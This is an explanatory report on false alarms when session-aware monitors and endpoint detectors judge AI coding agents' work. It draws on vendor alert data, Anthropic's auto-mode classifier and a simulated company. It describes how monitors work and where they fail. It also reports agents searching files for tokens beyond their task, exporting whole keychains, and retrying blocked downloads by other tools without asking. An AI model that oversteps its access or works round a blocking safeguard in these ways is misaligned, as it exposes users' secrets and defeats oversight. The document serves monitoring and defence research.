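# False alarms on legitimate engineering work in session-aware monitoring of AI agents

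## What a session-aware monitor sees

A session-aware monitor judges each action an AI agent takes in light of its earlier actions, in order to catch intrusions that unfold over several steps. Ordinary engineering contains the same steps. A person repairing a broken service looks around the system, obtains a password, gathers logs and sends some of them to someone who can help. An intruder who wants the company's data may do all of that in the same order. If the monitor flags the repair, it raises a false alarm, which interrupts work and wears down the people who have to answer it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts shown by Claude Code, a coding agent, and warns that people who approve so many stop looking closely at what they approve.

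### What an agent does and what it leaves on record

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by running commands, editing files and calling services. Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI are examples. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts these products share: a language model for reasoning, tools for acting on a computer, and a loop that carries messages between the two. When an engineer types a request, the model answers with a tool call, which is one action outside its own text, such as running a command or fetching a page. The surrounding program carries out the call and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next call. This repeats until the job is done. A session is the whole run, from the first request to the last output.

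A session leaves records at two levels. The application's log holds the user's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls and their outputs. Underneath, the operating system can record every program that starts, every file a program opens and every network connection. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected both kinds of record for 4,047 sessions. They ran each session in its own container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine, to be sure which events belonged to which session. The average session produced about 3,500 system events.

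The application log and the system log each leave a gap on their own. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is told to tidy up some code, reads a web page with hidden instructions, and plants a backdoor instead. The application log shows a script that ran successfully, and the system log shows a program writing to a file. Both entries would look the same if the agent had done its job. Their tool joins the two logs by tracing which program started which and by matching file names and addresses in the model's replies to later events on the machine. A second language model then reads the result. In one test, the tool reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. However, the test covered only a single planted attack, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate.

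King and colleagues' results are less encouraging about false alarms. Their benign agents did work that also required starting programs, searching through files and sometimes contacting outside addresses. On the system-level measures that best separated attacks from harmless work, the median benign session matched the median malicious one, and differences appeared only from about the ninetieth percentile up. Their detectors still got a useful signal from those extremes, but it is hard to tell from event counts whether a typical session is malicious.

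Giving a monitor more records does not necessarily improve it. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text because it could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they can carry hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier loses some information about where the agent got its details. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

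Other gaps come from how sessions are logged and collected. According to *Soei* (2026), the session logs that vendors' products keep are incomplete, and their format changes without notice. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains how a shared standard, OpenTelemetry, records each model call and tool call as a "span", one timed step of a longer trace. But by default these traces carry no identity that links sessions across different agents, according to *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026). If a developer moves from Claude Code to Cursor halfway through a task, the work therefore appears as two unrelated sessions unless someone adds custom instrumentation. Sending all the records to one central collector is also awkward because they may contain private source code and credentials.

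### Judging an action alone or in sequence

A stateless monitor judges each action with no memory of earlier ones. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a fully stateless monitor. A small judge model receives a single message or tool call, without the conversation, the agent's identity or the judge's earlier verdicts, and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. By default, the framework blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more.

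A session-aware (or stateful) monitor takes into account earlier actions from one or more sessions, though how much it retains varies widely. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls in the session so far before classifying the next call. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a monitor that examines a sliding window of the ten most recent calls. The detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) classifies the whole session after it ends, which suits audits and investigations but is too late to block anything. A cross-session monitor retains memory between sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, released CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for such monitors.

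Defenders want this memory because an intruder can divide an intrusion into a sequence of steps, called an attack chain, that each look harmless. Azarafrooz gives the example of an agent that lists files in one session, reads a configuration file in the next, summarises credentials in a third and sends a "report" to an outside address in a fourth. A stateless monitor would probably pass all four, since an operations engineer might plausibly request any of them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a real case, an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80–90% of a multi-stage intrusion after its operators had persuaded it that the work was authorised security testing. According to Azarafrooz, the steps in that campaign were malicious only when taken together.

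The case for tracking state across a session is strong, but if every step of an attack can pass for ordinary work, a series of ordinary steps can also look like an attack. Narayan and colleagues write that ChainWatch's detection rules target patterns that appear in documented attacks "but not in benign workflows". However, ChainWatch is a design specification that they traced through five attack scenarios. They didn't run it on any benign sessions, so the claim about benign workflows is an assumption.

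### Where the labels come from

Detection rules commonly take their labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, bases it on observations of real attacks. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes it as the foundation from which MITRE's own researchers build detection rules. ATT&CK separates attackers' methods, called techniques, from their reasons for using them, called tactics. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics for attacks on company systems.

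Reconnaissance is gathering information to plan an attack. Security people often use the word for any information gathering, but ATT&CK puts information gathering done from inside a system under a separate tactic, Discovery. Credential access is stealing account names and passwords, or keys and tokens that serve the same purpose. Persistence is keeping access after the first way in has closed, for instance by adding a login key or a scheduled job. Command and control is communicating with compromised machines to direct them, and MITRE says intruders commonly make this traffic resemble normal traffic. Exfiltration is stealing data, in practice by moving it out of the network. Older rules and studies also mention Defense Evasion, which MITRE split in April 2026 into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the defenders' tools), according to that month's edition of its *Updates* (2026).

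MITRE defines each of its 15 tactics in one line that begins "The adversary is trying to". A tactic is therefore a motive, which software cannot observe. A rule labelled Credential Access fires because a program opened a certain file or queried a certain store, and whoever wrote the rule assumed the motive in advance. That assumption works well on machines where almost only intruders do such things, but it is less reliable where coding agents do them too. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* documents agents setting off such rules on customers' computers.

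### A service that cannot reach its database

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a service cannot reach its database. The agent works through the problem in a sensible order, and a set of ATT&CK-based rules would label its steps roughly like this:

| What the agent does | Technique a rule might name | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the services running on the machine | System Service Discovery | Discovery |
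| Searches for the service's configuration and reads it | File and Directory Discovery; Credentials In Files if there is a password inside | Discovery; Credential Access |
| Takes the database password from the company's secrets store and tries to connect | Cloud Secrets Management Stores | Credential Access |
| Collects the logs and compresses them | Log Enumeration; Archive Collected Data | Discovery; Collection |
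| Uploads the bundle to a support system | Exfiltration Over Web Service | Exfiltration |

Each of these labels is reasonable. MITRE notes that intruders often explore with the operating system's native tools, which an agent would also use. It lists the big cloud providers' secrets managers among the places where intruders look for passwords. MITRE's *Archive Collected Data* (2020) covers compressing data before sending it out, which anybody with a large set of logs to send would also do. For the last step, MITRE notes that legitimate web services give an intruder cover because machines on the network may already communicate with them. One of ChainWatch's rules blocks a network call that carries sensitive data from a read within the previous five calls, and it would plausibly stop this upload.

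If the engineer's request is what it appears to be, the session is a look-alike, which is legitimate activity whose steps resemble an attack chain. Telling it apart from theft requires task context, which is information about who asked the agent to do what, where the agent is working and with what permission. The request itself explains the first two rows of the table, since diagnosing a connection requires finding out what is running and how it is set up.

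Judging the use of the password requires more context. Using it is routine if the company issued it for this service and the engineer's role includes diagnosing the service. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case that would get the same label but deserves a different verdict. An agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode blocks this because those tokens might belong to another task. Both agents were trying to get past a failed connection, but only the first had authorisation, meaning permission for the specific action and its scope, not just the general goal.

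Whether the monitor should flag the upload depends on whether the engineer named the support system or the company listed it as trusted, and on whether the logs contain customer data or passwords. Claude Code's classifier initially trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so it would treat a support system the company uses every week as external until someone adds it to the trusted list. The incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside snippet service. The classifier would treat that as exfiltration because the user may consider the script confidential.

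The agent's standing permission also matters. In Azarafrooz's benchmark, a written policy defines what counts as benign or malicious. The policy for an operations agent allows deployments and incident response within runbooks (a team's written procedures) and forbids the agent to raise its own privileges or touch production systems without approval. Under that policy, the database session could be proper or a violation, depending on whether an approval exists. In an emergency, the engineer might have used break-glass access, which bypasses normal approval and leaves a log entry for later review, so that entry would need to be checked instead. The request is the only one of these facts that the session's own record reliably contains. A monitor that reads only the session will miss the others, which are in the secrets store's access rules, the list of approved suppliers or the incident ticket.

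### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that a monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Both rates describe the monitor's performance, whereas the base rate is how common real attacks are among everything it examines. For example, a hypothetical company's monitor checks 10,010 sessions, ten of which are attacks.

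| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 109 | 9,901 | 10,010 |

The false-positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The false-negative rate is one in ten, and the base rate is about 0.1%. Of the 109 alerts an analyst opens, only 9 are real attacks, so the monitor's precision is about 8%. The remaining 92% is the benign share of alerts, which is easily mistaken for the false-positive rate but here is more than ninety times as large.

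With *b* for the base rate, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates, the relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,(1-\text{FNR})}{b\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}}$$

If error rates stay the same, precision rises to 47% with a hundred attacks among the same 10,000 benign sessions and falls below 1% with a single attack. For half the alerts to be real at the original base rate, the monitor could raise only nine false alarms in 10,000 benign sessions. The same monitor will therefore have much higher precision on a benchmark with a large share of attacks than in a company where attacks are rare.

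Published rates also depend on what the researchers count. Anthropic computes both error rates over single actions, while King and colleagues score whole sessions. Since a session contains many actions, a 1% false alarm rate over actions produces far more false alarms than the same rate over sessions. Definitions of "harmful" differ too. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch agents that overstep while trying to help, such as one that uses a credential it happened to find, with no attacker involved. Anthropic would count a flag on that action as correct, but a security team looking for intruders might count the same alert as benign.

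## Coding-agent work on developer machines that triggers attack alerts

On real laptops and servers, coding agents set off rules much like those in the database example. The alerts come from endpoint detection products, which run on each of a company's machines, record what programs do and compare it with rules describing how intruders typically behave. Vendors rely on these rules because many intruders use no malicious software that a scanner could recognise. The Hacker News cites a CrowdStrike finding that 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, as attackers were using valid credentials and trusted tools, which coding agents also use.

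Most of the rules that agents set off match a single action, sometimes together with the chain of programs that led to it. A session-aware monitor can use the resulting alerts as input, so it matters how often they are wrong and why. Two security vendors, Sophos and Intezer, published alert counts in the summer of 2026.

### Two vendors' counts

Sophos analysed seven days of data from June 2026, recorded by the behavioural detection engine on its customers' Windows machines. It selected the rule hits caused by programs that an AI agent had started, directly or indirectly. Among hits on rules that block an action outright, 56.2% were for Credential Access and 28.8% were for Execution, ATT&CK's tactic for running malicious code. Another 4.1% came from a protection mode that stopped agents from running programs with poor reputation scores. None of the programs Sophos examined in this last group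 looked malicious.

The engine also has silent rules, which record an action without stopping it. Evasion made up 38.5% of hits on these rules, command and control 34.0%, and execution only 11.1%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands in styles that intruders also use. The silent hits are probably the better guide to what a session-aware monitor would face, because it collects weak signals that wouldn't justify a block on their own.

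All these percentages count machines, so a laptop where an agent tripped a rule two hundred times counts the same as one where it happened once. They show how widespread each kind of hit is, but they are a poor measure of an analyst's workload. Sophos also gives no totals. The smallest totals that would produce the published percentages are 73 machines for the blocking tactics and 47 for a further breakdown of the credential rules. Larger totals would fit too, but percentages published to a decimal place may be based on only a few dozen machines. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the shift is not large yet. It gives worked examples but doesn't say how many of the hits proved harmless.

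Intezer, which sells software that triages alerts automatically, does have such a figure. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from the security operations centres of Intezer's customers, which are the teams that watch for intrusions. About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, were AI-related. Coding agents dominate that group, though it also includes employees connecting consumer AI services to company accounts and phishing emails that mention AI brands. Fishbein sorted the alerts into three categories:

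| Category | What it covers | Share of AI-related alerts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk, or unsafe use | A genuine exposure without a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise, or an attacker's operation that exploits AI adoption | 0.02% | 15 |

Fishbein defines the categories but doesn't describe how the alerts were sorted into them, and 73,000 alerts is more than a few analysts could read closely. The article does report how Intezer's own software handled the same alerts without human involvement. The software classified 79.8% of them as benign. It closed 81.7% automatically, escalated 5.4% to an analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. Comparing these figures with the table shows that at least 14% of the AI-related alerts were noise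 that the software didn't classify as benign. Since the software closed more alerts than it classified as benign, it must also have closed at least about 1,400 that it classified as suspicious or malicious.

For the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of the AI-related alerts were benign, except for one rule where 37% were. These figures are shares of alerts that were benign, though Fishbein calls them false-positive rates.

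AI-related alerts grew by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, with the sharpest acceleration in May. Fishbein describes the 685% once as growth in the number of alerts and once as growth in their share of all alerts. Intezer was taking on new customers in the same period, which would increase the number without necessarily changing the share. Fishbein also mentions 18-fold growth in six months but does not reconcile the two figures. The upward trend is clear enough, but extrapolating from either figure would be unwise.

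Both companies sell detection or triage products and studied their own customers. Intezer's product closes harmless alerts automatically, so Intezer benefits when such alerts are common. Sophos has an interest in showing that its existing rules work, and says they are "working exactly as designed". These interests don't make the cases wrong, and the cases are more informative than the percentages because they show what a developer was trying to do when the alert went off.

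### Saved passwords and other secrets

Much of the credential activity occurs because agents use the same websites and cloud services as the developers they work for, and those services require a login.

The most common blocking rule in Sophos's credential group accounted for 42.6% of the group's hits. It fires when a program uses Windows' Data Protection API to decrypt credentials saved by a browser. One cause was GStack, a widely used package of add-on skills for coding agents, which includes a skill that controls a browser so that an agent can work through a website. In Sophos's example, Claude Code invoked this skill, which then decrypted saved browser data. Sophos called the activity almost certainly benign because the chain of programs ran from the agent through the skill's browser software to the decryption. It still thinks the rule was right to fire, since the rule exists to block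 this kind of decryption.

In a case that is harder to dismiss as a false alarm, Claude Code shut down the running browser and started a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. It also listed the logins saved in Windows Credential Manager. According to Sophos, that listing alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call. The user had launched the agent with permission prompts switched off, so it could take each step without approval. The script's file name suggests that it decrypts a password, so perhaps someone was trying to recover one, but Sophos does not establish what the task was or whether it was legitimate.

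On a Mac, the equivalent store is the keychain. Fishbein describes an agent that needed to read one token but exported the whole keychain to a temporary file, briefly exposing every secret in it. Fishbein classed the alert as a security risk even though the agent's purpose was innocent. Elastic, which also sells endpoint detection, reports that its product blocked a Cursor session from exporting a decrypted keychain. The agent was trying to filter the keychain for tokens belonging to a project-tracking service and to its own tool connections.

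Reading a single keychain entry can be ordinary. Claude Code fetches its own login token that way, and Elastic notes that this is documented behaviour, although it also appears among the alerts. A rule that fires on any keychain access would treat this the same as broader keychain access. A monitor could distinguish them by scope without knowing much about the developer's intentions, provided that its records show which entries the agent read.

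In the most alarming case in the study, Fishbein found that Cursor had saved a copy of a running program's memory using a technique known for credential theft. Developers sometimes make such copies to find out why a program is misbehaving, and intruders make them to extract passwords. The chain of programs led back to the editor through temporary scripts, and Fishbein concluded that the agent had likely been troubleshooting. But the alert correctly identified the technique, and the file could have contained secrets.

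Fishbein describes this case under the heading of real attacks, but also says that no organisation's own agent caused a compromise. By the article's definitions, the case belongs under unsafe use. Moving one alert would not change the 94.1% figure, but the real-attack category has only about 15 alerts, so moving a few would shrink it noticeably.

### Downloads and installations

In one of the cases at Sophos, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to install Python by downloading the installer with a certificate-management tool that comes with Windows, and the detection engine blocked the attempt. The agent tried again one second later with a slightly different command. Ten minutes later, it made several more attempts with the same tool and then switched to a built-in file-transfer tool, which a different rule blocked.

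Both rules exist because intruders use these tools to fetch malicious programs without bringing a downloader of their own. The address showed that the file came from Python's official website, so the download was legitimate. Sophos is more interested in the agent's change of method after it was blocked. That behavior used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

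This is especially awkward for session-aware monitoring, because a monitor that remembers earlier blocks could reasonably treat a second method as a sign of determination and rate the session as more suspicious than any single download. Even when the address is harmless and the file is genuine, a company might well want to know that a security product refused the download several times and the agent looked for a way around it without asking anyone.

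One harmless task can also distort the statistics. Fishbein found that 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict came from a single rule at a single customer. The rule fired on a standard Windows tool for unpacking files and labelled the activity as lateral tool transfer, in which an intruder's tools are copied between machines inside a network. Inspection showed that a developer's agent was setting up a shell environment, the workspace in which it runs commands. Counting machines instead of alerts, as Sophos did, would have kept this one set-up from dominating the category.

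Sometimes an alert goes off before the agent has done any work. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop triggered an alert titled "Ransomware Operations detected" at several of Intezer's customers. Installers unpack files, run programs and arrange their own updates, and the rule classifies some of that behaviour as ransomware. Fishbein confirmed that the installer was authentic by its code signature, a cryptographic proof of who published the software.

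However, an analyst who closes an alert on seeing the name Claude could miss a real attack. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, a review of the company's investigations over the year to June 2026, found that fake AI installers were the largest group of genuine attacks, and most of them used the Claude brand. An installer's signature is therefore much better evidence than its name of whether it is legitimate.

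Other alerts come from the way language models write commands rather than from the task. Sophos has a rule, more than five years old, that looks for text formatting attackers used to disguise commands in PowerShell, Windows' scripting language. Agents now produce similar formatting in harmless commands, and the developer may never have looked at it. Sophos has already tightened the rule. The content of a command is better evidence here than its formatting, but a rule that matches formatting does not check the content.

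### Local servers, tunnels and start-up entries

Developers test web applications by running them on their own machines, where each one listens on a numbered port. An agent that starts an application needs to find a free port first. Fishbein describes a session in which Codex did this through PowerShell, then started a Python script from the project folder and saved its output in log files. This triggered an alert for a possible reverse shell, a connection that a compromised machine opens to an intruder to receive commands. The endpoint record alone was enough to identify the alert as false, because the command was readable and referred only to ports on the same machine, so there was no outside party to connect to.

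It was not enough in a similar case at Huntress, a company whose analysts monitor customers' machines. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a developer who was using Codex to build two web applications on a Linux machine. The agent checked whether one of them was responding, and Huntress' product flagged the check because an intruder might do the same to find out which services a machine runs. The command also looked suspicious because it chained several operations into one line and discarded error messages, as attackers tend to do. The analysts established that the check was legitimate by reading Codex's session and chat logs, where they could see what the developer had asked for.

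A public tunnel is riskier because it lets outsiders in. Developers use tunnels to show an unfinished application to a colleague or to let an outside service connect to it, without changing the company's firewall. In one environment that Fishbein reviewed, an AI code editor opened such a tunnel through the service ngrok, using the developer's own account. Fishbein judged that the intent was benign but the exposure was real. Even with benign intent, whether the tunnel was acceptable would depend on what it exposed, for how long, and whether the company allows tunnels at all.

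The longest chain in these accounts comes from a Mac that Elastic investigated in July 2026. A Claude Code session kept trying to reach a web application's login page through a public tunnel until it responded. The session then logged in with a user name and password and retrieved a summary of spending figures. It opened a second tunnel to a service on the Mac itself and set up background jobs to restart the tunnels and check that they were still working. Some of these steps set off existing rules, including one for persistence through an AI tool.

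Elastic considered two explanations. One was that the machine had been compromised and was reporting to its controller, which can produce repeated contact with an unfamiliar address. The password was also visible in the recorded commands. The other was that someone was using a private dashboard from elsewhere. The requests looked like that kind of use, and the addresses belonged to well-known free tunnel services. A status message in Russian meant only "check" and did not show who was behind the session. Elastic left the question open and advised analysts to record both explanations.

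Most of these steps would have been easy to dismiss individually. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so Elastic had to rebuild it from separate alerts. The full sequence looked worse than the individual steps, but it didn't show who was responsible. A session-aware monitor would have assembled the sequence sooner, but determining who was responsible would still have required seeing the developer's request or talking to the developer.

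In a smaller case from Sophos, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, from which programs run automatically, and the detection engine blocked it. The file name suggested that the script launched a file-conversion application, so the developer may only have wanted that application to start with the computer. Sophos could not see what the script contained and did not confirm the intent. It also says it would not expect a coding agent to write to that folder, so this is one of the few cases where knowing that an agent was responsible made the action more surprising.

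### Permission prompts switched off

Coding agents normally ask before they run a command or edit a file. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* describes a rule that fires when someone launches an agent with an option that removes these prompts or approves them automatically. Elastic labels the rule Defense Evasion, although developers usually choose the option to avoid having to approve each action.

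Running an agent without prompts is the main risk in the 5.8% that Fishbein classes as unsafe use, although the developer was doing legitimate work in every sample Fishbein examined. Launching agents this way was also the largest single source of false alarms, because it set off rules for code injection and for disabling security tools. Some sessions involved both a false alarm and a real exposure.

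It also explains the one rule with a benign share of only 37%. That rule is meant to detect ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste and run a malicious command. According to Fishbein, it fires on coding agents launched without prompts, and even the alerts that looked severe traced back to legitimate use. The remaining 63% count as something other than benign largely because Fishbein treats the missing prompts as a risk in themselves, so they are not evidence that the rule is good at finding ClickFix attacks. A security team that considered the setting acceptable would get a much higher benign share from the same alerts.

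There is a good argument for treating it as a risk. In March 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a software package that passes requests to language models. SentinelOne, another endpoint security vendor, reports that a customer's Claude Code session, running without permission prompts, updated to a poisoned version during ordinary work. The package contained code to steal credentials and keep access to the machine. SentinelOne says its product stopped the process in under 44 seconds, though this is the vendor's account of its own product. The session met the precondition Fishbein describes, and the developer's task was as legitimate as any in the Intezer data.

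A legitimate action can therefore still be unsafe. An action is legitimate if someone entitled to ask for it did so, and the evidence for that is in the request and the person's role. Its safety depends on what it exposes. The keychain export and the public tunnel were legitimate but unsafe, even though no attacker was involved. The LiteLLM update was also legitimate, but it let an attacker in.

The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as a true alarm. If only attacks count, about 99.98% of the AI-related alerts in Fishbein's data were false. If unsafe use also counts, the rate falls to about 94%. The difference is some 4,200 alerts, including most of those a developer's employer would want to act on. The Hacker News makes a similar distinction in its account of the Sophos study. It suggests that companies can usually quieten alerts about retried downloads and odd formatting, but should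 keep alerts about stored credentials even when a known agent is responsible.

### Real attacks among the alerts

The real attacks in the Intezer data have little to do with agents. Fishbein describes phishing emails that used the names of AI companies: a fraudulent payment request that cited a supposed contract with Anthropic, a false invitation to a Google Gemini advertising workspace, and an invitation to an invented OpenAI event. These count as AI-related because they mention an AI brand. Alerts reporting that a coding agent had run a password-stealing tool or opened a reverse shell were all caused by a developer's legitimate work or a faulty rule.

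Attacks make up a larger share of the cases that reach human investigators than of raw alerts. Over the year to June 2026, Sophos' investigators handled 86 cases tagged for AI involvement. Of these, 34 were attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules, and 27 merely contained an AI-related keyword. Leaving out the keyword cases, harmless developer tools made up 42%, against 94% noise in the Intezer data. The comparison is loose because the two companies use different categories, but one would expect a drop, since many harmless alerts never become a case. Someone who knows agents only from escalated cases will therefore think them more dangerous than someone who reads the raw alerts.

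Investigators have to establish that an agent took the actions before they can ask what it was doing. The actions appear under the developer's account, and Fishbein points out that the developer often doesn't know they took place. Activity the developer didn't know about used to be a strong sign that someone else had taken over the machine. Behaviour alone doesn't reliably identify an agent either. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports a small laboratory test in which two purely behavioural rules flagged every ordinary program the researchers had built to act like an agent.

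A machine running a coding agent can also have intruders on it. The Linux machine in the second part of Huntress' *Codex Red* had at least two, who were mining cryptocurrency and stealing keys and access tokens while the developer worked. When the developer complained to Codex about loud fans, the agent slowed the processor, which made the fans quieter but left the mining program running. Once Huntress' product was installed, its alerts covered both Codex's commands and the intruders'. Analysts would have missed the theft if they had closed every alert because a coding agent was active, and would have blamed the developer for part of it if they had treated every alert as hostile. They separated the two sets of commands by comparing Codex's session logs and chat history with the times of the alerts, which Huntress calls necessary but time-consuming.

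## Operations and incident response that resemble an intrusion

Production systems are the machines and databases that serve a company's customers. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep them running, and DevOps engineers build the pipelines that deploy software to them. Both jobs involve actions that match ATT&CK labels, such as logging in with elevated privileges, running commands inside live containers, reading whole databases and starting programs that no machine has run before. On a developer's laptop, these actions mostly expose the developer's own passwords. In production they can expose customers' data, so both false alarms and missed attacks do more harm there.

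AI agents are starting to do operations work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on sixteen kinds of infrastructure change, including rolling back a release, migrating a database, granting someone a role and rotating a credential (replacing it with a new one). An intruder with the same access might well grant a role or change a credential too.

### Emergency access

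*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book, describes break-glass access as bypassing authorisation completely. Engineers need it when their normal tools cannot make the repair, or when the outage has broken the system that grants permission. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* covers the case where a company's central login service goes down and its administrators need another way into their cloud accounts. A monitor would then detect someone entering by an unusual route, with high privileges, during a disruption.

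It can be hard to tell from the logs what the engineer does next. Barrett and colleagues note that a log entry for the opening of an interactive session gives no useful information about what the person did in it, and that even a full transcript may be difficult to review. Google therefore usually leaves the review of break-glass use to the engineer's own team, which might go through the past week's events at its regular meeting. Teammates know which systems a repair requires, and they notice if someone keeps opening one that it doesn't. A central team looks for outside intruders, because a single team may see only a couple of odd actions and not connect them with events elsewhere.

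Google has since made emergency access much harder to get. According to a description of its controls that Google updated in June 2026, most staff can no longer open a shell (a session that accepts any command) on a production machine. An SRE who needs a shell in an emergency must give a business justification and get a second person's approval, and Google keeps a complete transcript of the session. Temporary membership of a privileged role typically lasts less than a day. Engineers can act alone only when they would otherwise be locked out of the systems altogether.

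The same action can therefore be proper at one company and a violation at another. An emergency login with no second approver fits Barrett and colleagues' description of break-glass access, but under Google's current rules it would be a serious breach unless there was a lockout. A detection rule written for one company would be wrong at the other, even with identical logs.

### A simulated company with labelled look-alikes

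Outsiders cannot study a large provider's production logs, so Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 employees, including 30 site reliability engineers, and runs 23 services on 166 machines. It produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. Canale added 26 types of attack and labelled every event that belongs to one. The simulator also injects legitimate work that resembles an attack and labels it separately, so that researchers can trace a false alarm to its cause.

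There are six kinds of look-alike. The last column of the table gives the simulated attack that each resembles most closely.

| Legitimate work | What appears in the logs | Closest simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | A page to the on-call engineer, an approval request, break-glass access, production sessions and container commands | Break-glass access with no incident, then sessions on user data |
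| Routine SRE sessions | Production logins, privileged commands and container activity | A shell opened inside a container, then commands that explore it |
| Service launch | New jobs, new connections between services and new data access | A service calling another in a way it never has before |
| Nightly backup | Large reads and heavy copying between sites | Whole-table database reads, or copying at several times the usual level |
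| Profiling | A tool inspecting a running program to see where it spends its time | An unknown program attaching to a service and reading its memory |
| New software | Installations, updates and developers' own builds | An unsigned program running for the first time from a downloads folder |

One incident produces 20 to 70 events across six log sources, while routine SRE sessions produce hundreds of events a day. In the main experiments, each run covered 36 hours and contained 52 attacks and 40 to 55 look-alike cases.

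The incident and its malicious counterpart share most of their steps. In both, someone obtains emergency access, opens production sessions and runs commands in containers. They differ in whether there was an incident and what data the sessions touched. However, the simulated incident has no step in which diagnostic data leaves the company. A real incident that ended with logs being sent to a supplier would look more like a complete attack chain than anything Canale tested.

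The simulation is also easier to monitor than a real company would be. Every system is logged, and the tables linking people to their devices and services are complete unless an experiment removes them. Attacks are about as common as look-alikes, at roughly 35 a day for 200 people, so the share of alerts that turn out to be real is a poor guide to the share under ordinary conditions. The simulated engineers are human. An agent doing an SRE's job would presumably leave similar entries, but Canale did not include one.

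### How the detectors handled routine work

Canale compared eleven families of detector. The simplest checks each event against 29 known suspicious patterns, called signatures. Some are designed to fire on every break-glass grant or every shell a human opens in production, including legitimate ones. The signatures caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

Correlation rules add lookup tables, such as the on-call schedule, and count events over time. Other detectors learn the normal behaviour of each person and service, look for outlying hours of activity, or flag events in an unusual order. A graph neural network looks for unlikely connections, and a malware classifier examines new programs. Two further methods combine the resulting signals, one for each person or service and the other across linked people and services. Language models then review all the combined alerts,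 or all except the most severe.

Canale ran the correlation rules for 12 hours, then silenced each rule for the people and services it had flagged during harmless activity. These exceptions cut false alarms from 4,310 to 62 a day, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 69% to 60%. The method suits work that repeats, such as a profiler that inspects the same service every day. It is less suited to outages, which seldom provide an earlier example on which to base an exception.

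The method that combines signals for each person or service has a similar limitation. It maintains a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 and updates it with each new signal:

$$r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w), \qquad w=\frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

Here *s* is the signal's score, *f* is the number of times its rule fires per day, and *w* is its weight after the discount for frequency. A signal with a score of 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. The accumulated risk halves every six hours. The monitor raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals contributed or a single signal weighs at least 0.5.

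With this discount, false alarms fell to 30 a day, from 290 with a milder version, and the share of attacks caught stayed at 62%. Routine sessions benefit because they trigger the same rules every day. Incident response benefits much less, because rules that fire mainly during outages stay rare and keep most of their weight. The signals also fall on the same engineer within a few hours, which is the pattern the method is meant to detect. This follows from the formula, though Canale did not test it separately.

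### False alarms by cause

Canale gives one total for alerts involving look-alikes and does not break it down by cause. But several experiments changed the conditions for one kind of work, which gives a rough idea of that work's effect.

| Legitimate work | What Canale changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Night work by on-call engineers | Withheld the on-call schedule | False alarms from tuned rules rose from 67 to 76 a day |
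| Nightly backups | Checked data volumes without regard to the hour | 0.8 more false alarms a day |
| Service launches | Added a launch, a reorganisation and a holiday | False alarms from combined signals rose from 30 to 35 a day |
| New software | Added 300 harmless new programs per working day | False alarms barely changed, but detection of malicious new programs fell from 70% to 5% |
| Incident response and other look-alikes | Let a language model isolate accounts and machines automatically | 2 of 16 isolations a day hit legitimate work |

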